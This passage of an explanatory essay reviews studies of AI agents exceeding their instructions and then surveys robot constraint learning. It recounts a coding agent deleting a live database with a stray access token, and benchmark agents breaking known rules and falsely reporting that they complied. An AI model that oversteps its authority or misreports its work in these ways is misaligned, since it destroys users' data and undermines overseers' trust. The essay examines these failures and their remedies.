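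Signs of danger had almost no effect on how often agents acted, which was in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or live ones. A careful person would slow down before deleting something on a live system, and the wording gave these agents the same cue. Ji and colleagues tested only two levels of danger, so this comparison is cruder than the others, but there was hardly any difference in any of the five combinations.

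The study used fairly small models and simplified systems, so its percentages don't predict how often a current agent will cause an incident at work. The comparisons between versions of the same task are more informative, because the versions differed only in wording.

### Limits the agent could have found

In UnderspecBench, the agent often had to ask because only the user knew the answer. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests cases where the agent can find the missing requirement by checking its environment. Its 205 scenarios take place on a simulated iPhone. In one example, the user says "Delete old documents to free up space", which implicitly excludes current projects and files with no backup. An agent that deletes the largest old files frees the most space but may destroy irreplaceable work. To pass a scenario, the agent has to meet every criterion on a list,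 such as checking the backups before deleting anything.

The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios. On the 56 scenarios about irreversible harm, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, passing 50%. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs in which the agent met only some of the criteria, although it could have discovered the information it needed. In one common pattern, the agent acted on what it saw first, without checking things like the calendar or the current settings.

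The researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, so the pass rate doesn't measure how often agents handle ordinary requests correctly. Suppose every model can handle the same 900 out of 1,000 ordinary requests. The researchers would discard those 900, and a model that passed half of the remaining 100 would score 50% despite handling 95% of all the requests correctly.

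Many of the scenarios have little to do with safety. In one, the user wants to share a pair of earphones with a colleague, and the agent fails unless it switches the sound to mono so that each person hears everything. The agents couldn't ask questions, so they couldn't earn credit for realising that something was unclear.

### Newer agents

Both studies predate the latest models. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), using 286 tasks derived from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. The agents exceeded their instructions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, settings and harness. More reasoning made almost no overall difference (19.3% with low effort, 19.1% with high).

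The new study also found that the risk of harm made little difference to whether agents overstepped. In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when doing so would directly harm safety or privacy and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as those in the user's settings or old files (23.5%), than under instructions planted by an attacker (17.6%).

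These tasks came from known failures, so 19.2% isn't the rate to expect in everyday use either. Overstepping also isn't always harmful. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who asks which emails could be deleted and finds that the agent has already deleted some promotions. *OverAct* (2026) distinguishes between actions that go beyond the user's literal words, actions the user would object to, and actions that cause legal, financial or personal harm. A household might be pleased if a robot told to wash the plates also washed the glasses.

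Most overstepping seems avoidable. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tests agents on tasks where extra access is useful but unnecessary. The more capable models exceeded their authorisation in 43–61% of runs, but on 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded without doing so.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations and customer records for car rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

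The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. It found that some login credentials didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume (a storage disk rented from the company's cloud provider, Railway), although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

To delete the volume, the agent needed an access token, which works as a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The agent sent Railway a single request, which Railway's system carried out without requiring confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. The volume contained the production data, the live data that customers relied on.

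The backups seemed to be gone too. Railway's documentation had warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and on Saturday morning rental companies had customers at the counter whose bookings were missing. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway recovered the data, as Crane confirmed in a message of 27 April quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway used.

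Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full access, but Abdelwahab replied that narrower types existed and that PocketOS's token was the broadest type. He conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway's current documentation, *Public API*, suggests that each is partly right. A token created in the dashboard can cover a whole account, one workspace or one environment, such as staging. These types limit where someone can use the token, but the page lists none that would let them change domains without also letting them delete volumes.

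A narrower token of this kind might not have saved the database. The domains probably belonged to the live service, so the token would have needed access to the live environment, and the agent could still have used that access to delete the live volume.

### Unstated scope or an unenforced rule

Ji and colleagues present PocketOS as a case of unstated scope, in which the user meant the agent to work only in staging but the instruction did not restrict it to that environment. Crane argues instead that nothing enforced the agent's written safety rules.

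There is good evidence that stating the scope can help in general. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran paired tests that differed only in whether a passage stated what the user had authorised. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the passage and in none with it. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder containing some rubbish and an old-looking file with the only copy of the passwords for the live system. Three of the four agents deleted that file.

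A clearer scope might not have helped PocketOS, though. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If so, an instruction to stay in staging would not have stopped it, because it was already acting as if it were in staging. A rule against deleting any volume would have covered the case, but someone assigning a routine task has little reason to think of that.

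The same explanation quotes some of the agent's rules, including one against guessing and one against running destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Crane takes this as proof that the agent broke its rules, but deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the second rule, read literally, did not apply. That rule was misstated because its scope was too narrow. The rule against guessing did apply but was unenforced. It would also be very hard to enforce, because a program can check whether a command deletes something but can't easily check whether the model is guessing.

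The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. The agent wrote the explanation afterwards, in answer to a question, and a language model can produce a plausible confession that does not match what led to the action. The quoted rules are more reliable, since Crane says they are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own project rules.

Other agents do break rules after reading them. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could not fully complete without breaking a rule. In one version the user stated the rule in the request, and in another it appeared in an internal document that the task pointed to. The researchers also ran each task with and without persistence, meaning instructions to keep going until the work was finished and reminders whenever the agent stopped early.

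| Where the rule was | Broken without persistence | Broken with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

With persistence, 98.3% of the violations of document rules came after the agent had seen the rule. In one run, a research grant payment needed two signatures and had only one. The model noted that the exception procedure was for payments a bank had returned, used it anyway, and reported that it had followed the documentation. When the user stated the same rule, the same model still had not broken it after six reminders.

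These results support Crane's reading, with some reservations. The models ranged from 1.0% to 89.7% for document rules with persistence, and Lee and colleagues did not test closed models like the one PocketOS used. Also, neither version in the experiment put the rules where PocketOS's were, in the agent's standing instructions and project settings.

Crane's reading explains more of the PocketOS case, because even a perfectly worded rule would have been only text for the model to read. He concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing" and that enforcement belongs in the provider's systems. But a system can enforce only the limits that someone has put into it. PocketOS thought the token was only for domains, but Railway's access settings omitted that limit.

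### Naming the target and asking the user

The easiest remedy is for the user to name the exact branch, file or server. Among UnderspecBench runs in which the agent acted, this raised the share that went entirely right from 8.6% to 67.9%. The agent still overstepped in almost a third of these runs, partly because the user's intent could be vague even when the target was clear. Naming a target also doesn't prevent actions the user never asked for, such as the PocketOS deletion.

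A statement of what the agent may do covers more cases. Qu and colleagues found that removing this statement raised overstepping by 12 to 17 percentage points for every model they could compare across harnesses. Results from Lee and colleagues suggest that such limits should go in the request itself rather than in a handbook. In either place, the user has to remember to write them, and Implicit Intelligence is about the requirements that users leave out.

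An agent can make up for some of what the user forgot by asking them. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing the task, and in 21.6% of the runs in which they didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the harness and the type of task. This is still only an association, because the agents may have been more careful anyway in the runs in which they stopped to ask.

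Harnesses also differ in how readily their agents ask the user for guidance. In UnderspecBench, Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in its maker's harness but 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that the first harness gives the model an explicit way to ask. In Qu and colleagues' tests, the OpenHands harness, which asks before continuing, had overstepping rates of 0.2–4.5%, against 5.4–27.7% for three more permissive harnesses. But in *SNARE* (2026), which adapts its scenarios to draw out overstepping, OpenHands with the model GLM-5 had the highest rate of the 20 harness and model combinations, 57.2%. A harness that did well on a fixed set of tasks may therefore do badly on harder ones.

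A bigger problem is that agents ask questions when they notice missing information, and danger alone doesn't make them notice any. In UnderspecBench, agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but the rate hardly changed with how far the damage could spread. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent something definite to ask about. The PocketOS agent had a specific volume in mind, so it had no question about the target.

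The harness or the provider can instead require confirmation for every irreversible action, whether or not the agent has doubts. Crane wants a step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a person typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message. Ji and colleagues would keep a person involved mainly for changes to live services, such as routing or capacity. Agents did more than necessary in 60% and 77% of runs on the two groups of tasks involving such changes, compared with 14–38% on the other seven groups.

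But people may approve too readily. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the 93% is not an error rate. But someone who has approved dozens of harmless commands may not read the next one closely. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, programmers approved about half of the incorrect assertions even though checking them was the whole task.

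### Narrow permissions and reversible deletion

Permissions do not depend on the agent's judgement. If an access token doesn't allow deleting volumes, the deletion fails regardless of what the agent guessed or what the user forgot to say. An engineer can also check the token's permissions in advance, much as an inspector can test a robot against a contact force limit.

Permissions are also coarse-grained. An agent that needs to delete one old branch must have permission to delete branches, and that permission doesn't specify which of the three the programmer meant. Permissions therefore work best against actions far outside the task, such as deleting a live database during a staging job. Someone still has to set them correctly and keep broader tokens out of the agent's reach. PocketOS had left such a token in a file the agent could read.

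Making deletion reversible is the remedy that requires the least foresight. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but deletions requested by programs took effect at once. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published a week after the incident, announced that volumes deleted by programs would also stay recoverable for 48 hours. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups. Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of discovering the loss, so a 48-hour window would have been ample.

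A month later, another Railway customer reported a similar scare in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026). Railway's own agent had proposed replacing the customer's volume with an empty one. Railway holds such changes for review before applying them, and its support bot replied that the screenshots showed the change had been discarded, so the data should still be there. The customer did not confirm this in the thread.

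With an undo period, the provider only has to treat all deletions alike. Nobody has to predict which object matters or how an agent might delete it, and the rule doesn't need the list of exceptions that made "do not break things" so hard to write. By the side-effect measures, the agent loses no options until the 48 hours are over.

Even with the undo period, the service goes down until someone restores the data, and a deletion that nobody notices for three days becomes permanent. Railway's guide to database backups still warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups and recommends keeping separate exports. An undo period also cannot recall an email that the agent has sent to a customer or repair a broken plate.

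## Learning a shared constraint from demonstrations

A household robot needs the rule about plates before it starts work, and it can learn the rule by watching people who already follow it. Someone who has cleared the table every evening for years may never have put the rule into words, but a recording of them at work contains evidence of it.

Researchers call this approach inverse constraint learning. A program receives demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert doing tasks acceptably, and usually the reward for each task. It then looks for behaviour that would have earned more reward than the expert's. If the expert could easily have behaved that way but didn't, a constraint probably forbids it.

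### Finding one forbidden square

Suppose a robot works on a five-by-five grid of squares and loses 1 point for each move up, down, left or right. The expert has to get from the left end of the middle row to the right end. The straight route takes 4 moves, but the expert goes up one row, across and down again, which takes 6. Only the straight route is shorter, so at least one of the three squares between its ends must be forbidden.

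In two more tasks, the expert walks straight down the grid, once in the second column and once in the fourth. Both walks cross the middle row, so the squares where they cross it are safe, and the forbidden square must be the centre one.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | ? | Safe | ? | Safe | ? |
| Row 2 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
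| Row 3 | Safe | Safe | Forbidden | Safe | Safe |
| Row 4 | ? | Safe | ? | Safe | ? |
| Row 5 | ? | Safe | ? | Safe | ? |

The demonstrations leave nine squares open. The expert never entered them, but never gave up any reward to avoid them either.

Chou and colleagues work through a similar grid in which the robot can also move diagonally and the forbidden squares form a U. Before any demonstration, any set of squares could be the forbidden one, so there are 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, possibilities.

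| Demonstrations | Candidates left, using only where the expert went | Candidates left, also using shorter routes the expert avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

Much of the evidence about the constraint comes from the routes that the demonstrations avoid. The last three candidate constraints differ on two squares, and no further task could distinguish between them, because any shorter route through one square also passes through the other.

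Chou and colleagues also prove that a program can identify with certainty only the outer layer of a forbidden region, no thicker than the distance the robot can cover in one step. Any route to the middle has to cross that layer, so the layer alone is enough to explain why the expert avoided the route. This limit seems fairly harmless, since a robot that stays out of the whole outer layer can't reach the middle.

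### A game between two players

Chou and colleagues find the better routes by random sampling, which is very hard for a robot with many joints and tasks that last a thousand steps. Kim and colleagues replace the sampling with a game between two parts of the training program, a policy player and a constraint player. They want the policy π with the highest reward J(π, r) that meets this condition:

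J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c) for every constraint c in a class C

Here π_E is the expert's policy, and C contains all the constraints the program is willing to consider. In words, the robot must be at least as safe as the expert, whichever of these constraints is the real one. The game goes in rounds:

1. The policy player trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current candidate c, using the Lagrangian method. The limit on its cost is the expert's own cost, J(π_E, c).
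2. The constraint player looks at all the policies so far and picks a new c from C that makes them look as bad as possible next to the expert. It maximises the sum of J(π_j, c) − J(π_E, c) over past policies π_j, minus a term that keeps its choice from swinging wildly.
3. After the last round, the program keeps the candidate that does best on data it had set aside.

The grid starts with no constraint, so the policy player sends the robot straight across the middle row. The constraint player then penalizes the squares that the robot used and the expert avoided, and the policy player has to find another route.

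Kim and colleagues prove that at least one of the candidates is good enough. A policy trained under it earns at least as much reward as the expert, and its cost under the true constraint c* satisfies

J(π, c*) − J(π_E, c*) ≤ ε̄T

T is the number of steps in a run. The regret ε̄ measures how much better, per step, the constraint player would have done on average by choosing the best single constraint in every round, and it shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. The proof relies on each policy being at least as safe as the expert under its own round's candidate constraint. If the policies were much less safe than the expert under c*, the constraint player would have scored far better by choosing c* every time, so its regret would be large.

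Over a run of 1,000 steps, a regret of 0.001 allows the robot to break one more plate than the expert. The expert doesn't have to be perfect, but a robot that learns from someone who breaks a plate every week may also break one every week. The guarantee also assumes that C contains the true constraint and that the program has the right reward.

### Why one task forbids too much

The guarantee covers only the demonstrated task, so a constraint can satisfy it and still be useless for any other task. Suppose the program has only the expert's first walk across the grid. Once the constraint player penalizes the middle row, the expert's detour through row 2 and another through row 4 are equally short. If the robot goes through row 4, the constraint player also forbids the squares on that route that the expert didn't use.

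Training makes this worse, because it usually keeps some randomness in the policy so that the robot explores. Such a robot has some chance of entering any square it can reach. The constraint player then gains by forbidding all 18 squares that the expert never entered, although 17 of them may be safe. The robot can still cross the room as well as the expert, but it can't walk down the second column.

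Kim and colleagues address this by using several tasks with the same constraint. Each task has its own reward and policy, but a single constraint player uses the data from all of them and may choose only constraints that every expert satisfied. On the grid, the two extra walks show that eight more squares are safe, so nine are wrongly forbidden instead of 17.

### How many experts are enough

Kim and colleagues give a condition under which demonstrations determine the true constraint exactly, apart from its scale. A policy on the grid can be described by how often it takes each of the 4 actions in each of the 25 squares, which gives 100 numbers. Its cost is a weighted sum of these numbers, so the limit on cost is a flat boundary in a 100-dimensional space. Just as two points determine a line in two dimensions and three points determine a plane in three, the program needs 100 distinct experts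 to determine this boundary.

Each of these experts must be optimal, none may be a mixture of the others, and the constraint must reduce the reward each of them can get. A kitchen with 10,000 states and 10 actions would require 100,000 such experts. Kim and colleagues call these assumptions strong and consider recovering the constraint exactly to be the wrong goal. A robot needs to know the constraint only in places it might go while pursuing its rewards.

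Their weaker guarantee assumes that tasks come at random from some fixed distribution. The number of tasks it requires is of the order of

log(N/δ) × (2T)²/ε²

where N is the number of constraints in the class, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails and ε is the accepted error. With that many tasks, the robot will on average be nearly as safe as the expert on tasks it has never seen, and earn nearly as much reward.

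The number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of N, so learning can still be feasible with a huge class of constraints, though a small class takes fewer tasks. If exactly one square on the grid is forbidden, N is 25. If any set of squares might be forbidden, N is 2²⁵, and with δ at 5% the program needs about three times as many tasks.

A guarantee about the average over tasks provides little assurance about rare tasks. If a household uses its best china at one dinner in 300, a constraint that ignores the china will barely change the average.

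### An ant and a maze

Kim and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot called the ant, with one task at a time. One hidden constraint limited its speed, and another kept it on one side of a slanting line. The researchers trained the expert policies with the true constraint and recorded each one 20 times.

| Method | Error in the position constraint | Error in the speed constraint |
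|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 1 round | 0.052 | 0.249 |
| Kim and colleagues, 10 rounds | 0.000 | 0.006 |
| Chou and colleagues, adapted | 0.311 | 0.246 |

The final policies also earned more reward than the experts. They broke the position rule less than the experts did, but the speed limit somewhat more. The comparison with Chou and colleagues' method isn't quite fair, because Kim and colleagues had to replace its original sampling step to make it run on tasks this long.

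In these tests, the program considered only linear functions of the ant's speed or position. Someone had already chosen the quantity and the form of the rule, so the program only had to find the numbers. It also needed good demonstrations to find them exactly. When the researchers added noise to the expert's actions, the learned constraint no longer matched the true one, although the robot was still as safe as the expert and earned more reward.

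The program had much less help in the maze experiment. The ant had to get from the left side of a maze to one of ten goals on the right. It could walk through the walls, but each step inside one carried a penalty that the program could not see. A neural network had to learn from the experts' routes where the walls were.

A network trained on data from one goal learned walls that didn't exist, which would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training a separate network for each goal and then combining the ten, by either averaging their outputs or taking the highest, didn't work either. This makes sense, because if a corridor leads to only one goal, the other nine networks would classify it as forbidden. A single network trained on all ten goals together recovered roughly the right maze.

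This is good evidence that varied tasks help. But all ten goals were in the same column of the same maze, and the new tasks that matter for a household robot would differ more from the old ones.

### Learning without the reward

Both methods need to know the reward the expert was pursuing. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removes this requirement by assuming that the demonstrations are safe and allowing only mixtures of them.

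Suppose one expert spends 10 minutes a day near the hob and none near the baby, another does the reverse, and a third avoids both. A robot that copied them on 40%, 40% and 20% of days would average 4 minutes near each. This robot must be safe, because if every expert meets a limit on average time near the hob and baby, any mixture of their policies does too. Any other policy with the same averages is also safe, even if it follows routes that none of the experts took. Spending 10 minutes near each might not be safe, since the real limit could be 10 minutes in total.

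Lindner and colleagues prove that this safe set is as large as it can be without further assumptions. For any policy outside it, some constraint fits all the demonstrations and forbids that policy.

Kim and colleagues object that a robot restricted in this way only replays what experts have done, so it can't generalise usefully and may do very badly on a new task. The objection is largely right on small grids. When rewards are linear, one of the demonstrated policies is always among the best in the safe set. In Lindner and colleagues' grid tests, their method did exactly as well as picking the best demonstration, until they changed how the robot moved.

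The objection seems too strong for their driving test. The program learned from cars that turned left or right at a junction, and then had to drive straight on. It stayed safe and performed well, while the program that picked a demonstration did much worse. The method restricts averages of features such as speed, which a car can keep within range on a new route. But sometimes the search found no policy inside the safe set, and the car stood still before the junction. This caution can be a serious drawback when there are few demonstrations.

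The two groups also differ over whether a shared penalty could replace the constraint. Lindner and colleagues prove that sometimes no single penalty makes two experts with different rewards both optimal. In their driving tests, learned penalties usually prevented crashes, but the cars broke speed limits and drove too close to others, especially on a new task. Kim and colleagues reply that the result does not affect their method, which gives the constraint a different weight in each task. In the plate arithmetic, too, each task needed a different penalty.

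### What the program learns about a tree

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints* and the other work above treat the learned constraint as a rule about the world, such as where the walls are. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as an advantage over penalties. In its example, a constraint rules out a state in a new environment regardless of how things move there or what the rewards are.

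*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that the learned rule usually also depends on the expert's vehicle or body. Suppose a driver must not hit a tree. A safe driver also never gets so close, at such a speed, that the car can't avoid it. The recordings therefore look the same whether the rule is "do not hit the tree" or "do not get into a state from which you will hit the tree". Control engineers call the set of all such states, including the collision itself, the backward reachable tube. The paper proves that, under ideal conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers this larger set.

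For example, a robot that moves at 1 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s² needs 0.25 m to stop. A heavier robot that brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs 1 m. If the expert is the heavy robot, the program learns to stay a metre away from the table at that speed. A light robot that follows this rule will be safe but needlessly slow, and it may be unable to get through a narrow kitchen.

In theory, transfer works better from an agile expert to a clumsier robot. If the expert can stop almost at once, the learned set is nearly the same as the tree itself. The clumsier robot can then learn its own stopping distance during training, provided that the training accounts for how the robot moves.

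Qadri and colleagues used Kim and colleagues' algorithm and about 200 tasks to test this with two simulated cars that had to avoid a round obstacle. The learned sets resembled the ones they had computed directly, and the set for the less agile car was larger.

The result helps explain some earlier success. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), constraints learned from the simulated ant also worked for a small point-shaped robot and for an ant with two disabled legs. Qadri and colleagues note that research in this field often uses agile systems, for which the two sets are almost the same. Expecting constraints to transfer as well between a person and a robot arm would be risky, because the two differ a good deal in how fast they can react to a sliding plate.

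For future work, they suggest learning from several robots that move differently and forbidding only what all the learned constraints forbid. In the braking example, this would reduce the distance from 1 m to 0.25 m.

### Safer training and video

Trying out policies during training is dangerous outside a simulator. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid this by learning from the demonstrations how the robot moves. Their program makes small random changes to the expert's actions and predicts what would follow. If a changed version would get more reward in the long run than the original, the program treats it as forbidden.

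In four simulated mazes, the learned and true forbidden regions overlapped by 0.707 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier method scored 0.425, even though it also had recordings that could include unsafe behaviour. On five simulated robot tasks, the new method had 35–97% fewer violations than the earlier one, but a version of the ant still broke its constraint in about 15 of every 1,000 steps.

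Too much caution also remains a problem. One of the rival methods tested in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) tended to forbid so much that the robot failed at complicated handling tasks. The paper's own method reduced safety costs by 30–92% compared with an agent trained without constraints.

Other researchers have moved from recorded joint positions to video. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, track a few points on each object and learn how far apart objects must stay and how they must be oriented. In one test, the program used video of a person turning a hammer and inserting it to divide the task into three stages and learn constraints for each. This is closer to how a household might teach a robot, since nobody needs to attach sensors.

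Inferring limits can be useful even when they are easy to write down. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) describes a robot that helps another robot carry things. An engineer could look up the partner's joint limits in its datasheet, but the helper doesn't have the datasheet, so it infers the limits by watching its partner in an open space. It then uses them on a new task with obstacles.

### What people still write by hand

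These methods relieve people of writing the constraint itself, but they need other inputs.

| Method | What people supply | What the program infers |
|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues | The cost of each task, how the robot moves, the space in which the constraint applies | Which parts of that space are forbidden |
| Kim and colleagues | The reward for each task, the class of constraints | One constraint from the class |
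| Lindner and colleagues | The features | Limits on averages of the features |
| Zhang and colleagues | The reward, in the main version | The constraint, how the robot moves |
| Qiu and colleagues | Formulas for distance and orientation, control limits, the form of the objective | Thresholds, weights, how the objects move |

The reward matters most when it is incomplete, because the program can mistake a missing cost for a constraint. Suppose the expert on the grid avoided the centre square because of a cold draught. If the reward counts only moves, the program concludes that the square is forbidden and applies that constraint to every task. Chou and colleagues require known costs for a related reason. Without them, one cannot tell whether an expert took a detour to avoid a penalty or because it suited the task.

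Some methods infer the reward and the constraint together. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) splits what it learns into a reward for the task and a constraint that applies to all tasks. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) handles demonstrations from experts with different preferences. On its six-by-six grid, some experts liked walking on grass and others on rocks, but all of them had to avoid water. The program sorted unlabelled recordings into the two types and learned that water was forbidden. Someone still had to specify the number of types, the list of terrains and a threshold for how much evidence justifies a constraint.

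The choice of features can matter just as much. If a program records only where the robot's arm is, it may learn to avoid the shelf where the plates stood during the demonstrations. Once someone moves the plates, the robot will still avoid that shelf, even though it is empty. Qiu and colleagues' use of points on objects would solve this, because their constraints move with the object. Their formulas could require a robot to keep a cup upright or a hammer away from a plate, but they can't express the requirement that the plate stay in one piece.

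So the person who would have forgotten the plate rule now has to remember to include plates in the list of features. This is easier, because a general list of household objects could work for many homes, and nobody has to define every way of mistreating each object. But if the list leaves out plates, no number of demonstrations will reveal the rule, as with the unbroken vase.

### What the expert never showed

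Even with good features, a demonstration reveals a constraint only if the expert had some reason to break it. If a person washes plates slowly because that cleans them better, being careful gives up no reward, so there is no higher-reward behavior for the program to rule out. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't distinguish between two constraints that differ only in states the expert never visits.

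The program then has to guess what is unsafe. The most careful version of Chou and colleagues' method marks a square as unsafe only when no other explanation fits, so it would let a robot into all nine open squares on the grid. Lindner and colleagues take the opposite approach and don't guarantee that anything outside the demonstrations is safe. In Shah and colleagues' tests on grids with two types of expert, about 13% of the squares the program marked as forbidden were safe, mostly because no expert had happened to go there.

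Whether forbidding or allowing unfamiliar actions does less damage depends on the situation. A rule that forbids them will stop a robot from dropping a phone, since no expert ever dropped one, but it will also stop the robot from breaking a window in a fire, since ordinary recordings contain no fires. A permissive rule would allow both.

Recordings of careful people also rarely show what to do after a mistake. If no expert ever let a stack of plates begin to tip, the robot has no example of how to steady one. The robot will make different mistakes than a person would, so it is likely to reach such states more often.

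Jaywalking in Tempe was probably common enough for a program to learn from. Recordings of Uber's operators would have shown them slowing down for jaywalkers when driving on would have saved time. A program could have inferred from this that it should slow down too, but only if its features identified a person pushing a bicycle as someone to avoid.

Letting the program choose its demonstrations partly solves this problem. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes an algorithm that picks the start and goal of the next demonstration to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible. On the grid, it could prompt the expert to walk the length of rows 1, 4 and 5. If all nine open squares are safe, those three walks would show it. The household could do the same for plates by asking someone to clear the table in a hurry, which gives that person a reason to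 be careless. The robot needs some other source of knowledge for emergencies such as kitchen fires, because nobody will start one as a demonstration.

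## Robots given rules in ordinary language

Large language models offer another way to fill gaps in a robot's safety rules. An owner can tell the robot in plain English what to avoid, or leave the model to supply the rules that a human helper would take for granted. These models have learned from written accounts of kitchen fires, which nobody would start just to train a robot, and from text about allergies, medicines and broken crockery.

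### Safety that depends on meaning

Sinha and colleagues distinguish physical safety, which means staying out of a set of unsafe physical states, from semantic safety, which means respecting common-sense constraints that depend on what objects are and what people do with them. A semantically unsafe robot might give a peanut snack to a person with a peanut allergy, let a one-year-old have a whole blueberry, or put a blanket on a space heater. The robot's movements could be exactly the same if the blueberry were for an adult. They also describe an owner who asks a robot to clean the kitchen and expects, without saying so, that it won't mix bleach with ammonia, which would release toxic gas.

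A robot can't easily work out such rules from positions and shapes alone, because it also has to know that people eat blueberries and that heaters produce heat. To use established methods for physical safety, a designer would need a description of the world that includes these meanings and how they change over time. Sinha and colleagues consider this extremely hard, and call listing all the rules infeasible because there are so many rare cases.

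They assert this last point without proving it, but a rough count supports it. A house with 200 products contains 19,900 pairs that a robot could combine, and there are more cases to list if the danger also depends on who is in the room. A general rule such as "never mix cleaning products" covers many pairs at once, but it also forbids adding stain remover to a normal wash, so the robot still needs judgement to apply it.

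Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of safety, and they place hazards on a spectrum according to how much they depend on context and how long the harm takes to appear. The plate rule involves both kinds. Whether a plate is broken is a physical question, but knowing that the robot may break an egg and not a plate requires some understanding of what each is for.

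### Rules written from injury reports

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used AI models to write what they call robot constitutions, sets of rules in ordinary English that guide a model's decisions about what a robot should do. The AI models start from photographs of real scenes and hospital reports of injuries, and generate undesirable scenarios along with rules to prevent them. A later step merges the rules into constitutions of different lengths.

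A rule based on one accident can be too broad. After a burn, a model might write that the robot must never carry anything hot, which would stop it from serving soup. An automatic amending process therefore looks for cases that a rule handles badly and revises the rule to account for them. A designer does something similar when adding exceptions for eggs and windows to "do not break things", but a model can work through far more cases. The process still can't record a decision that the household has never made, which was Hart's second reason for open texture.

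The ASIMOV benchmark was built to test robot constitutions on about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. The score is the share of cases in which a model's judgement of what is desirable matches people's.

| Rules given to the model | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| None | 83.6% |
| The laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction | 85.1% |
| Best generated constitution | 87.7% |

(The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is lower because it averages these results with those from an adversarial mode.)

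The generated constitution reduced the model's disagreements with people by a quarter, from 16.4% to 12.3% of cases. That is useful, but the model already agreed with people in five out of six cases without any rules, so most of its judgement came from its training. The constitution also outperformed Asimov's laws, but he wrote those for stories, so the result doesn't show that a model writes better rules than a safety engineer would.

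Anthropic faced a similar choice between rules and judgement for a software agent. It had used a list of standalone principles in training its Claude models. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) replaced that list with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Anthropic wants Claude to generally put safety first, meaning not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

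Reasons and firm rules are both useful for a kitchen robot. A robot that knows uncut blueberries are a choking hazard for infants can apply the same reason to grapes, even if nobody mentioned them. A firm rule against giving blueberries to infants doesn't cover grapes, but it is easier to check and still works when the robot reasons badly.

### Following a written limit in a picture

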